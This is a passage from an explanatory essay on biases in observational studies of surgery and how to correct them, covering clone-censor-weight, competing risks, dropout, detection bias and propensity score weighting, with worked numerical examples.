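Some of the remaining disagreement may not be due to bias. Hernán and colleagues attribute most of it to differences in how long the women were past menopause and how long each study followed them. In their reanalysis, the hazard ratio was 0.84 for women within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for the others. *Coronary heart disease in postmenopausal recipients of estrogen plus progestin therapy* (Toh, Hernández-Díaz and colleagues) also raises the possibility that the extra risk is limited to the first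 years of use and to women who start late. If so, two sound studies should get different results when their participants differ in time since menopause and are followed for different periods.

Studies usually avoid prevalent-user bias by admitting only people who have not used the treatment for a set period before time zero. Studies of people already on a treatment are still useful for deciding whether to stop or switch. SPORT's disc patients had already received the six weeks of conservative care required for entry, and anyone who recovered during that time never enrolled. SPORT can therefore inform the choice to switch to surgery after conservative care has failed, but it would understate how well conservative care works for someone whose back pain has just begun.

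### Putting every patient in both arms

Even if a study of lung cancer surgery starts follow-up at diagnosis, its results can be biased, because nobody knows on that day who will have the operation. Maringe and colleagues addressed this with a method called clone-censor-weight.

The first step is to copy each patient's record into every arm. The arms are then identical at diagnosis because they contain the same people.

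The second step is to censor a copy, meaning stop following it, once the patient does something that its strategy rules out. Ann, Bill and Carol are hypothetical patients. Ann has surgery on day 29, the median wait in the study, and lives through the year. Bill dies on day 60 without having surgery. Carol never has surgery and is alive at the end of the year.

| | Copy in the surgery arm | Copy in the no-surgery arm |
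|---|---|---|
| Ann | Alive for the full year | Alive until day 29, then censored |
| Bill | Dies on day 60 | Dies on day 60 |
| Carol | Alive for six months, then censored | Alive for the full year |

Bill's death counts in both arms because he had followed both strategies up to then. He had not had surgery, but he still had four months to have it. A simple comparison would have counted his death only in the no-surgery group. Ann's first 29 days also count in both arms, so her survival through them does not favour either arm.

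Cloning, however, only postpones confounding. Copies leave the no-surgery arm when patients have surgery, and those patients tend to be younger and fitter, so the arm is increasingly made up of people who were likely to die anyway. At six months, the copies of patients who have not had surgery leave the surgery arm, so those who remain tend to be younger and fitter.

The third step corrects for this by inverse probability weighting, which here means giving each remaining copy a weight of

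1 ÷ (probability that a copy of a similar patient would still be in the arm).

Suppose an arm begins with ten fit and ten frail patients, who all survive the first six months. Seven of the fit patients and two of the frail ones have surgery in that time.

| After six months | Fit copies left | Weight of each | Frail copies left | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery arm | 7 | 10/7 = 1.43 | 2 | 10/2 = 5 |
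| No-surgery arm | 3 | 10/3 = 3.33 | 8 | 10/8 = 1.25 |

Without weights, the surgery arm would contain 7 fit and 2 frail patients, and the no-surgery arm would contain 3 fit and 8 frail patients. Weighting makes each arm represent 10 fit and 10 frail patients again.

Real patients differ in more than one way, so Maringe and colleagues used regression models to estimate the probabilities. The weights in the no-surgery arm also change over time, because patients have surgery on different days. In a toy example from their tutorial, a patient who never has surgery starts with a weight of 1.23, which rises to 1.35 after day 40 and 1.52 after day 61. In the surgery arm, copies can depart from their strategy only when the six months run out, so each copy needs only one weight calculation.

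### From 22 points to 11

Of the 2,309 patients in the study, 1,241 had surgery within six months and 1,068 did not. The table shows how many were alive after a year under each analysis, with 95% confidence intervals for the difference.

| Analysis | Surgery | No surgery | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped by the treatment they went on to have | 88.4% | 66.0% | 22.4 (18.1 to 26.9) |
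| Cloned and censored, without weights | 84.5% | 67.2% | 17.3 (14.6 to 20.1) |
| Cloned, censored and weighted | 82.6% | 71.2% | 11.4 (7.9 to 15.3) |

Cloning mainly lowered estimated survival in the surgery arm, because 156 patients died within six months without an operation and their deaths count in both arms. Weighting mainly raised estimated survival in the no-surgery arm, where the remaining fit patients also represent those who left the arm to have surgery.

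The simple comparison implies one extra survivor at a year for every four or five patients, and the weighted analysis implies one for about every nine. Surgery still seems to help, but only about half as much. The first confidence interval does not come close to including 11.4 because these intervals allow for chance but not for bias.

(Cloning also makes the data look more plentiful than they are, since Bill's death appears twice. Maringe and colleagues therefore calculated their intervals by redrawing the patients at random 1,000 times and repeating the cloning, censoring and weighting on each sample.)

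Whether 11.4 is right depends on several assumptions. The most doubtful is that there is no unmeasured confounding, meaning that among patients with the same recorded characteristics, who had surgery was unrelated to their chances of survival. Before weighting, the patients who had surgery differed from the others on every recorded characteristic except sex. After weighting, the arms were similar on all of them at six months. This is a useful check on the calculation, but it covers only recorded characteristics. Maringe and colleagues mention social support and care after the operation as possible unmeasured confounders.

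I would worry more about changes in patients' health between diagnosis and surgery. The fitness scores date from diagnosis. If a patient got worse in the following weeks and the surgeon cancelled the operation, the scores would still describe someone fit for surgery. Some of the deaths in the no-surgery arm would then come from that deterioration, and the 11.4 points would overstate the benefit.

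The models that produce the weights must also be correct. If the chance of surgery falls steeply after age 80 but the model assumes it falls steadily from 70, the weights will be wrong for both the youngest and the oldest patients. Poor balance after weighting can reveal such a mistake, and analysts can then change the model.

Positivity has to hold throughout the six months, not only at diagnosis. Maringe and colleagues tried to ensure this by including only patients fit enough to be candidates for surgery. In the example above, two frail patients stand in for ten, so one unexpected death among them would count as five deaths. If no frail patient had had surgery, there would have been no one to give the weight to.

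Surgery has to be much the same for every patient, which Maringe and colleagues think is reasonable because lung cancer operations are fairly standard. They left out patients with missing data, including 13.5% with no fitness score, so the result may not apply to everyone with the disease.

There is some evidence that clone-censor-weight can give the right answer. Hansford and colleagues describe a study by Boyne and others that compared shorter and longer chemotherapy for colon cancer. When the investigators grouped patients by how long their treatment had lasted, shorter treatment seemed to triple the death rate (hazard ratio 3.33). With clone-censor-weight, the ratio was 0.96, the same as in a randomised trial. The exact match is partly luck, because the interval ran from 0.43 to 2.14, but the method did remove an error that had misled earlier studies.

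### Other ways to handle the wait

A landmark analysis is simpler. Researchers pick a date by which most operations have taken place, such as six months after diagnosis, drop everyone who has died by then and group the rest by whether they have had surgery. In the example of the useless operation, a landmark at three months leaves two groups of 450 people, with 50 deaths in each, and the false benefit disappears. However, the result applies only to people who live to the landmark. If an operation kills some patients within days, a landmark at six months will miss those deaths.

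Another option is to treat whether a patient has had surgery as a variable that changes over time. Ann would count as untreated for 29 days and as treated from then on. Delayed entry is similar but uses separate models for treated and untreated time. Both methods keep the early deaths in the analysis. They estimate the effect of surgery from the moment a patient has it, whereas clone-censor-weight estimates the effect of a plan to operate within six months, including the risk of dying before surgery.

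This made little difference for the lung cancer patients. The time-varying analysis gave a gap of 10.9 points, close to the 11.4 from clone-censor-weight. Pilleron and colleagues found a much larger difference between the methods in English patients whose colon cancer had spread to other organs.

| Gain in one-year survival with surgery, in points | Ages 50 to 74 | Ages 75 to 84 |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped by the treatment they went on to have | 39.2 | 42.1 |
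| Time-varying treatment | 31.7 | 35.9 |
| Delayed entry | 30.6 | 35.3 |
| Landmark at six months | 14.1 | 23.2 |
| Clone-censor-weight | 16.6 | 15.6 |

The smallest estimate is not necessarily the least biased. Within six months, 36% of the younger patients and 56% of the older ones died. If a patient died in that time without an operation, clone-censor-weight counts the death in both arms, which makes the arms' results more similar. This is correct for estimating the effect of a plan to operate within six months on people who have just been diagnosed. But some of those who died were never well enough for surgery, and these deaths are of little use in estimating the effect of the operation on a patient who is about to have it.

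The colon cancer data did not include patients' fitness, so none of the methods could adjust for it. Pilleron and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that the landmark result is higher for older patients because those still alive at six months were the fittest. Fitter patients are more likely both to have surgery and to survive the year, so all five figures may be too high.

Researchers can also emulate a sequence of trials, as in the hormone therapy reanalysis. For surgery, they might start a new trial every week and compare patients who have the operation that week with eligible patients who don't. Ann, who had surgery on day 29, would be in the no-surgery group of the first four trials and the surgery group of the fifth. Researchers then pool the trials and account for the same people appearing repeatedly.

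A sequence of trials makes better use of the data than choosing one starting date per person. Hernán and colleagues (2016) describe a woman who could have started hormone therapy in any of 120 months, each of which could serve as a time zero. Unlike cloning, a sequence of trials also allows an estimate resembling the intention-to-treat effect, because each person's group depends on what they do at the start of each trial. But the comparison is now between operating immediately and holding off for the moment. Many patients in the comparison group will have surgery a few weeks later. Unless researchers censor those patients and weight the rest, the later operations will shrink the difference between the groups, as crossover did in SPORT.

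Hansford and colleagues give an example in which the choice of design changed the conclusion. An early study of cholesterol-lowering statins compared people who had taken them for more than four years with people who had not taken them. The odds of lung cancer were 77% lower among the long-term users, but the comparison had both immortal time bias and prevalent-user bias. When Dickerman and colleagues compared people who started statins with people who did not, in a sequence of emulated trials, the hazard ratio for cancer was 1.02 (0.99 to 1.05), in line with randomised trials.

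### What an emulation should report, and what it leaves unsolved

Readers can check for these errors only if the researchers report when each person became eligible, joined an arm and started follow-up. *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial* (Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, 2025) presents the TARGET guideline, a 21-item checklist of what such studies should report.

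It mainly requires researchers to describe the target trial and its emulation component by component, as in the lung cancer table above, so that readers can see any mismatch. Researchers should also state the assumptions behind each estimate, including those about confounding, and show how much the results change under different choices. If they clone patients, they should report the number of real people as well as the number of copies, and compare the arms when they begin to differ. Comparing them at diagnosis would be uninformative because cloning makes the arms identical at that point.

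TARGET also recommends that researchers say in the abstract that the data are observational and avoid the phrase "emulated trial", which readers could mistake for a randomised trial. Maringe and colleagues used the phrase throughout their tutorial, published five years before the guideline. Cashin and colleagues did not design the checklist to measure a study's quality. A paper could report all 21 items and still be badly wrong, for example if the patients' fitness was not recorded, even if the paper stated this clearly.

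Emulation removes errors that researchers introduce when they define the groups and choose when follow-up begins. It cannot supply data on an unmeasured confounder, correct a wrong date of surgery or recover the outcomes of people who drop out. Hernán and colleagues (2016) say that even when eligibility, assignment and time zero coincide, confounding and other biases can make causal conclusions suspect.

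It also cannot account for patients' expectations. Patients in ordinary medical records generally know which treatment they had, so researchers can only imitate an unblinded trial. This probably matters little for deaths from lung cancer but a great deal for back pain, and a database of spinal operations contains no placebo operations for comparison.

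## What if one group is followed for longer or examined more often?

Two arms can start follow-up on the right day and still not be comparable. Surgeons may follow their patients for longer than physiotherapists do, lose touch with fewer of them, or check them more closely for complications. Any of these differences can make one treatment look better than another that is equally good.

### Five years against two

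Suppose a complication occurs at a steady rate of 4 per 100 person-years, with or without surgery. A person-year is one person at risk for one year, so 100 person-years could be 100 people followed for a year or 20 people followed for five. At this rate, the chance that a patient has had the complication by year t is

1 − e^(−0.04t),

which is 18.1% after five years and 7.7% after two. A study that followed its surgical patients for five years and the others for two would find the complication in more than twice as many surgical patients.

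One remedy is to divide the number of events by the time at risk. The figures below are for 1,000 patients in each arm.

| | Surgery, followed for 5 years | Conservative care, followed for 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the complication | 181 | 77 |
| Person-years at risk | 4,532 | 1,922 |
| Rate per 100 person-years | 4.0 | 4.0 |

(The surgery arm has 4,532 person-years rather than 5,000 because patients stop counting as at risk once they have had the complication.)

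The other remedy is to compare both arms at two years and ignore what happened later. Researchers usually do this with survival curves, which show the share of patients still free of the event at each moment. The standard method for drawing them is Kaplan–Meier. Each time a patient has the event, the analyst multiplies the current share by the fraction of patients still under observation who did not have it. Patients whose follow-up ends early count until the day it ends, so the method works even if the length of follow-up differs between patients. Cutting both curves at two years discards three years of data on the surgical patients.

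### When the danger comes early

A person-time rate corrects for unequal follow-up only if the risk stays constant, and after an operation it seldom does. In SPORT, 7% of the disc patients who chose their own treatment and had surgery needed another operation within one year, and 9% within two. The rate for these patients would be about 7 reoperations per 100 patients a year in a one-year study, but about 4.5 in a two-year study. Gillam, Ryan and colleagues (2010), in *Competing risks survival analysis*, found a similar pattern in Australian records of hip replacements for osteoarthritis. Among patients under 70, 1.4% had a revision (a repeat operation to remove or replace part of the implant) in the first year, and about 0.5% a year did after that.

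An extreme example shows how much this can matter. Of 100 people who have an operation, ten die that day and none of the others die for five years. Of 100 similar people who don't have it, four die every year, at even intervals.

| | Surgery | Conservative care |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 2 years | 10 | 8 |
| Deaths per 100 person-years, first 2 years | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Deaths within 5 years | 10 | 20 |
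| Deaths per 100 person-years, all 5 years | 2.2 | 4.4 |

If researchers follow the surgical patients for two years and the others for five, they will find death rates of 5.6 and 4.4 and conclude that surgery raises the rate by a quarter. Following everyone for five years would show that surgery halves it. Dividing by person-time does not correct this error, because the two-year figure includes every surgical death but only a small part of the safe period afterwards.

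Using the same horizon for both arms removes this error, but the result still depends on the horizon chosen. Surgery looks worse at two years and much better at five. The hazard ratio, the usual summary of such data, also describes this situation poorly. It compares the arms' death rates from moment to moment, and a single figure is informative only if the ratio stays roughly constant. Here the ratio is very high on the first day and zero afterwards.

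Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, propose a different summary for such cases. If S(t) is the share of an arm still alive at time t, the restricted mean survival time up to a chosen time τ is

RMST(τ) = ∫₀^τ S(t) dt,

the area under the survival curve from the start to τ. It is the average time that people in the arm spend alive during that period. In the example, 90% of the surgical patients live through all five years, which gives an average of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 years. In the other arm, survival falls steadily from 100% to 80%, so the average is also 4.5 years. Twice as many people have died without surgery, but they died later, and at five years the two exactly offset each other.

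At two years, the averages are 1.80 years with surgery and 1.92 without, a difference of about six weeks. If the same pattern continued for ten years, surgery would have the longer average, at 9 years against 8. The result therefore still depends on τ, which researchers should choose before they see the curves. It also depends on how ill the patients are. As *Bias and precision of methods* points out, the difference between two restricted means reflects the baseline risk as well as the treatment's relative effect, so a gain of two months among frail patients can't be assumed for fitter ones.

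### Patients who don't reply

Cutting the curves off at the same follow-up time assumes that patients who leave early would have fared like those who stay. When this assumption is false, dropout is called informative. Complete-case analysis, the simplest way to handle missing outcomes, excludes every patient whose outcome is missing, and its results can be badly misleading when dropout is informative.

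The study of one-knee and two-knee replacement that Hansford and colleagues cite is open to this bias because it included only patients who replied at 12 months.

In an invented example, each arm has 1,000 patients, 400 of whom are in pain three months after surgery. A year after surgery, 60% of those 400 and 10% of the others have poor function, so the true rate is 30% in both arms. In the one-knee arm, 90% of patients with pain and 90% of those without it reply, and the replies correctly show 30% with poor function. In the two-knee arm, only half of the patients in pain reply because they are tired of dealing with hospitals.

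| Two-knee arm | Patients | Replied | Poor function among those who replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| In pain at three months | 400 | 200 | 120 (60%) |
| Not in pain | 600 | 540 | 54 (10%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 740 | 174 (23.5%) |

Replacing both knees now appears to spare 6.5% of patients from poor function, although it makes no difference.

People who don't reply seem to differ somewhat from people who do. *The Effect of Age, Sex, Area Deprivation, and Living Arrangements*, which used British knee-replacement data, compared 66,769 patients who completed questionnaires before and after surgery with 25,167 who did not. The second group more often lived in deprived areas and had slightly worse knee scores before the operation (16.8 against 18.6). Response also varies by procedure. Hutchings, Neuburger and colleagues (2012), in *Factors associated with non-response in routine use of patient reported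 outcome measures*, found that 85% of English knee-replacement patients returned the later questionnaire, compared with 65% of varicose vein patients.

Some evidence suggests that unequal follow-up matters less than one might fear. In *The Association Between Preoperative Patient-Reported Health Status and Postoperative Survey Completion*, response rates ranged from 41% to 97% between hospitals, but the quality-of-life scores of responders and non-responders before surgery differed by less than 2 points out of 100. However, the missing scores are the ones from after surgery, and those could still differ. Some researchers have used late responders as a stand-in for non-responders. *A Narrative Literature Review of Bias in Collecting Patient Reported Outcomes Measures* describes two such studies, and both found that late responders tended to report poorer outcomes.

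Inverse probability weighting can correct this, just as it does when researchers clone patients and censor the clones. Half the patients in pain replied, so each of their replies counts twice. Nine in ten of the others replied, so each of theirs counts 1.11 times. The weighted number with poor function is 240 + 60 = 300 out of 1,000, which is correct.

Multiple imputation fills in the missing outcomes instead. Analysts model the outcome using the patients who replied, draw a plausible value from the model for each missing outcome, and repeat this many times. They analyse each completed dataset and combine the results, so that differences between the results widen the confidence interval. In the example, the model would give patients who had been in pain and did not reply a 60% chance of poor function, and the average would again be 30%.

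Both methods assume that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, those who replied fared like those who didn't. Weighting also needs a correct model of who replies, while imputation needs a correct model of the outcome. Suppose that, among the patients in pain, only 40% of those with poor function replied, compared with 65% of those who could walk well. The researchers would still have 200 replies from the 400, but only 96 would report poor function. Weighting would then give 25.2%, and nothing in the data would reveal the error.

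Worst-case bounds avoid the assumption. If all 260 patients in the two-knee arm who did not respond did well, 17.4% of the arm had poor function, and if they all did badly, 43.4% did. The same calculation for the one-knee arm gives 27% to 37%. The true difference could be anything from 19.6 percentage points in favour of replacing both knees to 16.4 points against. These bounds are rarely useful because their width always equals the sum of the percentages of patients with missing outcomes in the two arms, here 26% and 10%.

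A middle course is to ask how different the missing patients would have to be to change the conclusion. Among SPORT patients who chose their treatment, 17% of surgical patients and 14% of non-surgical patients had missing data at two years. Weinstein and colleagues tried filling each gap with the patient's starting score or most recent score, and the one-year benefit on pain stayed between 9.0 and 11.3 points. They describe their checks as accounting for missing data "in the most conservative fashion", but a harsher check would assume that the missing surgical patients had not improved at all and that the missing non-surgical patients had improved as much as those who replied. The two-year benefit would then fall from 10.2 points to about 3. Missing patients would have to differ very sharply between the arms to erase the benefit. The similar dropout rates make this less likely but don't exclude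 it, since surgical patients might stop replying because they are disappointed and non-surgical patients because they have recovered.

### Patients who die or go home first

Some patients leave follow-up because the outcome can no longer happen to them. For example, a man who dies with his artificial hip intact will never need it revised, so his death is called a competing event. A standard Kaplan–Meier analysis treats him like a patient who moved away. Treating him this way assumes that he still had the same chance of a revision as patients who were alive.

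*Statistical analysis of arthroplasty register data* illustrates this with five patients who each have a hip replacement. Three need a revision and two die without one. The actual share revised is 60%, but the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 100%, because the method assumes that the two who died would also have needed a revision had they lived. An alternative, the cumulative incidence function, counts the patients who died as never having a revision, and gives 60%.

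The choice can change how the arms compare. Gillam and colleagues compared two kinds of partial hip replacement in patients aged 75 to 84 who had broken a hip.

| | One-piece implant | Modular implant |
|---|---|---|
| Died by the end of the study | 56% | 27% |
| Revised within 5 years, Kaplan–Meier | 6.3% | 5.6% |
| Revised within 5 years, cumulative incidence | 4.3% | 4.3% |

In the Kaplan–Meier analysis, the one-piece implant had a significantly higher revision rate (p = 0.006). The difference was not significant when deaths were treated as competing events (p = 0.1). More patients with the one-piece implant died, so fewer were left who could need a revision.

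Gillam and colleagues regard the Kaplan–Meier figures as overestimates. Sayers, Evans and colleagues (2018), in *Are competing risks models appropriate to describe implant failure?*, reply that Kaplan–Meier and cumulative incidence estimate different things. Kaplan–Meier estimates how often the implant would fail if patients did not die first, which a surgeon needs to know when choosing between implants. An 80-year-old patient or a hospital planning its budget needs the cumulative incidence, which estimates how many patients will have a revision before they die.

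This seems right, but the surgeon's figure, unlike the patient's, depends on the assumption that death is unrelated to the risk of revision. Sayers and colleagues think this holds as far as anyone knows, while Gillam and colleagues believe that patients who are likely to die are less likely to have a revision. The doubt is serious because surgeons have good reason to avoid operating again on someone who is dying.

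The assumption is plainly false when the competing event is discharge from hospital. Martinuka, Hazard and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological biases in observational hospital studies of COVID-19 treatment effectiveness*, analysed 478 patients at a hospital in Barcelona. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the risk of dying in hospital was 55.3%, because the method treated patients well enough to go home as if they were as likely to die as those still in the wards. Counting discharges and transfers as competing events reduced the estimate to 38.1%.

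Cumulative incidence can also mislead when an operation kills many patients, because fewer survive to have later complications and the operation can look safer on every outcome except death. Researchers who use cumulative incidence should therefore report deaths next to the complications.

### Finding more by looking harder

Even with equal follow-up and no dropout, one arm may get more scans and check-ups than the other. Suppose 20% of patients in both arms have a complication. The surgeons' checks detect 90% of these complications, while patients in conservative care see a doctor less often and only 50% of theirs come to light. The observed risks are

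0.9 × 20% = 18% after surgery and 0.5 × 20% = 10% under conservative care.

Surgery seems to multiply the risk by 1.8 because of detection bias, which arises when people look harder for outcomes in one arm or judge them differently there. An operation would have to cut the true risk from 20% to about 11% to look no worse than conservative care. Adjusting for patients' age or health can't correct this bias, and enrolling more patients makes the ratio more precise but no less wrong.

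Blood clots after surgery are a well-studied case. Clots in the deep veins of the leg often cause no symptoms, though they can travel to the lungs and kill. *Evaluation of surveillance bias* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) examined an American measure that rated hospitals by how many surgical patients developed clots. According to HealthDay, a health news service, the analysis covered 954,926 discharges from 2,786 hospitals. Hospitals with higher quality scores gave more patients preventive treatment, yet had higher clot rates after adjustment for patients' risk.

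The likely explanation was that some hospitals scanned for clots more often than others. The medical news site MDedge reports that, per 1,000 discharges, the quarter of hospitals that scanned least did 32 scans and found 5.0 clots, while the quarter that scanned most did 167 scans and found 13.5. A patient choosing a hospital by its clot rate might have avoided the ones that checked for clots most thoroughly.

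Hospitals that scan more may also have patients who are more prone to clots, so this comparison does not prove that scanning caused the whole difference. *Ultrasound surveillance for deep venous thrombosis and subsequent venous thromboembolism* provides more convincing evidence from a trial that randomised injured patients to routine ultrasound scans or none. Doctors found 15 times as many lower-leg clots in the scanned group (risk ratio 15.48, 7.62 to 31.48), and 2.4 times as many higher up (1.04 to 5.39). Scans do not cause clots, and randomisation should have given the groups similar numbers of them, so nearly all of the difference must arise because scanning detected more of them.

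Scanning patients more often can also change their outcomes, because doctors treat the clots they find. *Hemostatic abnormalities after trauma resuscitation* describes a single-centre trial in which routine scans led to fewer lung clots but had no effect on mortality. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury* is less favourable, reporting that routine scanning finds more leg clots without reducing lung clots. If scans do prevent harm, patients in an arm with more scans are treated differently as well as measured differently, and the definition of the estimand has to include whether the extra care is part of the intervention.

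The best remedy is to give both arms the same visits, tests and questionnaires on the same schedule. Researchers who use old records can't arrange this, but they can count the scans in each arm and report any imbalance. They can also restrict the comparison to problems found at visits that both arms had. For example, if surgical patients return at six weeks, three months and a year, but the others return only at a year, the one-year examination gives the fairest comparison of complications that last that long.

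Another remedy is to have someone who does not know the patient's treatment judge the outcome. This works well for a scan that a radiologist can read without seeing the notes, and less well for a physical examination, where a scar can reveal the treatment. Blinding corrects for differences in how outcomes are judged, but it can't recover outcomes that were missed because one group was scanned less often. A blinded assessor also doesn't help with pain scores, because patients rate their own pain.

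Researchers can also choose outcomes that come to light whether or not anyone looks for them, so that extra checks don't produce extra cases, as they do when a better monitor on an AI system records more harm. Death is the obvious choice, and an emergency admission for a clot in the lungs is better than a clot seen on a routine scan. A repeat operation is less reliable, because a surgeon who sees a patient often has more chances to recommend one. The most dependable outcomes are often rare, however. In the SPORT disc group whose patients chose their own treatment, no surgical patient died around the time of the operation, so comparing those deaths would have revealed almost nothing about the safety of surgery.

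## How far can statistical adjustment make unequal groups comparable?

Even if researchers start both arms on the right day and examine them equally often, the patients may still differ. Statistical adjustment can deal with differences recorded before treatment. In the hospital example, standardisation was enough because patients differed in only one recorded trait, fitness. With 20 yes-or-no traits, there are over a million possible kinds of patient, and most kinds would have nobody in at least one arm, so researchers have to rely on a model.

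### Regression, matching and weighting

Regression models the outcome. In its simplest form, the analyst fits an equation such as

outcome = a + b × surgery + c × starting pain + d × age + …,

where "surgery" is 1 for patients who had the operation and 0 for the others. The number b is the estimated difference between surgical and conservative patients who had the same starting pain, age and so on. Weinstein and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this in SPORT, with about 20 traits that included the clinic and the patient's health insurance.

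Regression is least reliable when the arms are far apart. Analysts often measure the gap with the standardised mean difference (the difference between the arms' averages divided by the typical spread within an arm) and commonly aim for less than 0.1. SPORT's surgical and conservative patients were about 0.8 apart on starting pain. The equation above assumes that each extra point of starting pain changes the outcome by the same amount, and if that is wrong, b can be wrong too. If surgeons had refused every frail patient, the equation would still produce an estimate for frail patients by extrapolating from fit ones.

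Matching pairs each patient in one arm with a similar patient in the other and drops anyone without a partner. Exact partners are scarce when there are many traits, so analysts usually match on the propensity score,

e(x) = Pr(surgery | x),

which is the probability that a patient with recorded traits x has surgery. Among patients with the same score, the surgical and conservative groups have the same mix of recorded traits on average, even though individual patients differ. Nobody knows the true scores, so analysts estimate them, usually with a logistic regression of treatment on the traits.

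Li, Schuemie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of large-scale propensity score adjustment strategies*, used matching to compare two blood-pressure drugs, metoprolol and lisinopril, in American insurance records. Before matching, 25.1% of metoprolol patients and 6.6% of lisinopril patients had an irregular heartbeat. After matching, the figures were 13.0% and 13.3%. The metoprolol figure fell by about half because many metoprolol patients with an irregular heartbeat had no counterpart on lisinopril. Matching is meant to estimate the effect on people who received the treatment, but here it could do so only for those who could be matched.

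Inverse probability weighting keeps every patient in the analysis. Each surgical patient gets a weight of 1/e(x) and each conservatively treated patient a weight of 1/(1 − e(x)), where e(x) is the probability of surgery for a patient with characteristics x. In the hospital example, 700 of the 750 fit patients had surgery, so e(x) is 0.933 for a fit patient, compared with 0.4 for a frail one.

| | Patients | Weight of each | Weighted number |
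|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, fit | 700 | 1/0.933 = 1.07 | 750 |
| Surgery, frail | 100 | 1/0.4 = 2.5 | 250 |
| Conservative, fit | 50 | 1/0.067 = 15 | 750 |
| Conservative, frail | 150 | 1/0.6 = 1.67 | 250 |

Each arm now represents the whole hospital, and the weighted risks of death are 10% and 15%, the same as with standardisation. But the five deaths among fit patients in conservative care count as 75.

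### What unequal numbers cost

If outcomes vary equally in both arms, with variance σ², the difference between the two averages has variance

σ² × (1/n₁ + 1/n₀),

where n₁ and n₀ are the sizes of the arms. For N patients split evenly this is 4σ²/N, so a lopsided study is as precise as an even one with 4n₁n₀/(n₁ + n₀) patients. SPORT's 528 surgical and 191 conservative patients had the precision of 4 × 528 × 191/719, or about 561 patients split evenly. The imbalance was like losing 158 patients at random.

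Enrolling more people in the larger arm soon adds little. With 191 conservative patients, the equivalent size cannot exceed 4 × 191 = 764, however large the surgical arm grows.

Weighting costs further precision, because the average comes to depend on a few heavily weighted patients. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

(sum of w)² / (sum of w²),

where w is each patient's weight. In the hospital's conservative arm, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 11,667, so the effective size is 1,000,000/11,667, or about 86. The arm has 200 patients but the precision of 86. The surgical arm, whose weights are much more even, falls only from 800 to 700.

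### When almost everyone gets the same treatment

Under inverse probability weighting, a patient treated conservatively who had a 90% chance of surgery has a weight of 10. At 99% the weight is 100, and at 99.9% it is 1,000, so a single unusual patient can dominate an arm's estimated outcome.

*Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky, 2016) compares medical spending between ethnic groups in an American survey. Ethnicity is not a treatment, so the comparison is descriptive, but the arithmetic is the same as for estimating a treatment effect. One Asian woman had a body mass index of 55.4, which made her traits far more typical of the White group. She carried 32.9% of the total weight of the 1,446 Asian respondents, so their effective sample size was at most 1/0.329², or about nine people. The weighting also left the two groups' average body mass index further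 apart than before.

One remedy is trimming, which means dropping patients whose scores are close to 0 or 1. The result can depend heavily on the cut-off. In the same survey, the estimated gap in spending between White and Hispanic respondents was $699 with everyone included, $1,326 after dropping scores outside 0.05 to 0.95, and $1,171 after dropping scores outside 0.1 to 0.9.

Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky propose overlap weights instead. Each patient is weighted by their probability of having had the other treatment, which is 1 − e(x) for surgical patients and e(x) for conservatively treated patients. No weight can exceed 1, and analysts don't have to choose a cut-off. In the survey, no Asian respondent carried more than 0.09% of the weight. When outcomes vary equally in both arms, overlap weights also give the most precise estimate of any weights that balance the groups in this way.

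Both remedies change the question the study answers. In the earlier example, where surgery helped only fit patients and lowered their risk of death by 5 percentage points, the methods would give different results for the same 1,000 hospital patients.

| Method | Fit patients in the population it describes | Average benefit, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of 1/e(x) and 1/(1 − e(x)) | 75% | 3.75 |
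| Overlap weights | 44% | 2.2 |
| Matching in pairs | 33% | 1.7 |
| Trimming to scores between 0.1 and 0.9 | 0% | 0 |

None of these results is wrong. Trimming removes every fit patient because their propensity score is 0.933, but a slightly looser cut-off of 0.95 would have kept them all and given an estimate of 3.75. Regression has the same problem, though it is harder to see. If the equation includes fitness but assumes that surgery has the same effect on everyone, it gives 2.2, the same as overlap weights, and the researcher may not realise that this estimate describes a population with a larger share of frail patients than the hospital has.

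Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky argue that the overlap population is often the one worth studying, since it consists mainly of patients whom doctors might reasonably treat either way. Their argument works well for a surgeon deciding a borderline case. But *A Unified Framework for Causal Estimand Selection* (2024) objects that it can be hard to say exactly who is in this population, and *A framework for causal inference in the presence of extreme inverse probability* (2020) raises a similar problem with trimming. Researchers can help readers see who is included by publishing a table of the weighted patients' ages, symptoms and other traits.

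Unequal arm sizes can also cause trimming to discard comparable people. If a trial randomly assigned 1,000 people to surgery and 20,000 to conservative care, everyone's propensity score would be about 0.05. A rule that kept only scores between 0.1 and 0.9 would discard the entire trial, even though its arms were exchangeable. The cut-off therefore has to account for the arms' relative sizes.

Treatment groups in surgical studies can overlap very little. *Concomitant acromioplasty is associated with enhanced structural healing, long-term durability* compared two groups of patients who had a torn shoulder tendon repaired, one of which also had bone shaved from the tip of the shoulder blade. The average propensity score was 0.64 in the group that had the extra procedure and 0.16 in the other. Only about 28% of patients fell in the main region of overlap, yet the analysts dropped 18 people and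 kept 716. Most of the patients they kept had few comparable patients in the other arm, so the favourable result in the title depends heavily on the statistical models.

### A Swiss cohort with 297 patients in one arm and 73 in the other

Gugliotta, da Costa and colleagues (2016), in *Surgical versus conservative treatment for lumbar disc herniation*, applied inverse probability weighting to 370 patients whose herniated discs were bad enough to need care at a hospital in Aarau, Switzerland. Doctors chose the treatment, and 297 patients had a discectomy while 73 had exercises, advice and painkillers, with injections if those failed. By the formula above, this split gives the same precision as about 234 patients divided evenly.

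The arms in Gugliotta and colleagues' study started with almost the same back pain, 7.8 and 7.7 out of 10. The largest recorded difference was in country of origin, with 86% of the surgical patients coming from Switzerland, compared with 63% of the others. The researchers estimated each patient's propensity score from the starting values of the outcomes, age, sex, body mass index, social status, employment and country of origin. After weighting, no significant differences remained on any of these.

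Weighting on country of origin alone would reduce precision. Of the 301 Swiss patients, 46 had conservative care, so each of the 46 would represent 6.5 people. Each of the 27 foreign patients in conservative care would represent 2.6. These weights would reduce the effective size of the conservative-care arm from 73 to about 64, and weighting on the other traits would probably reduce it further.

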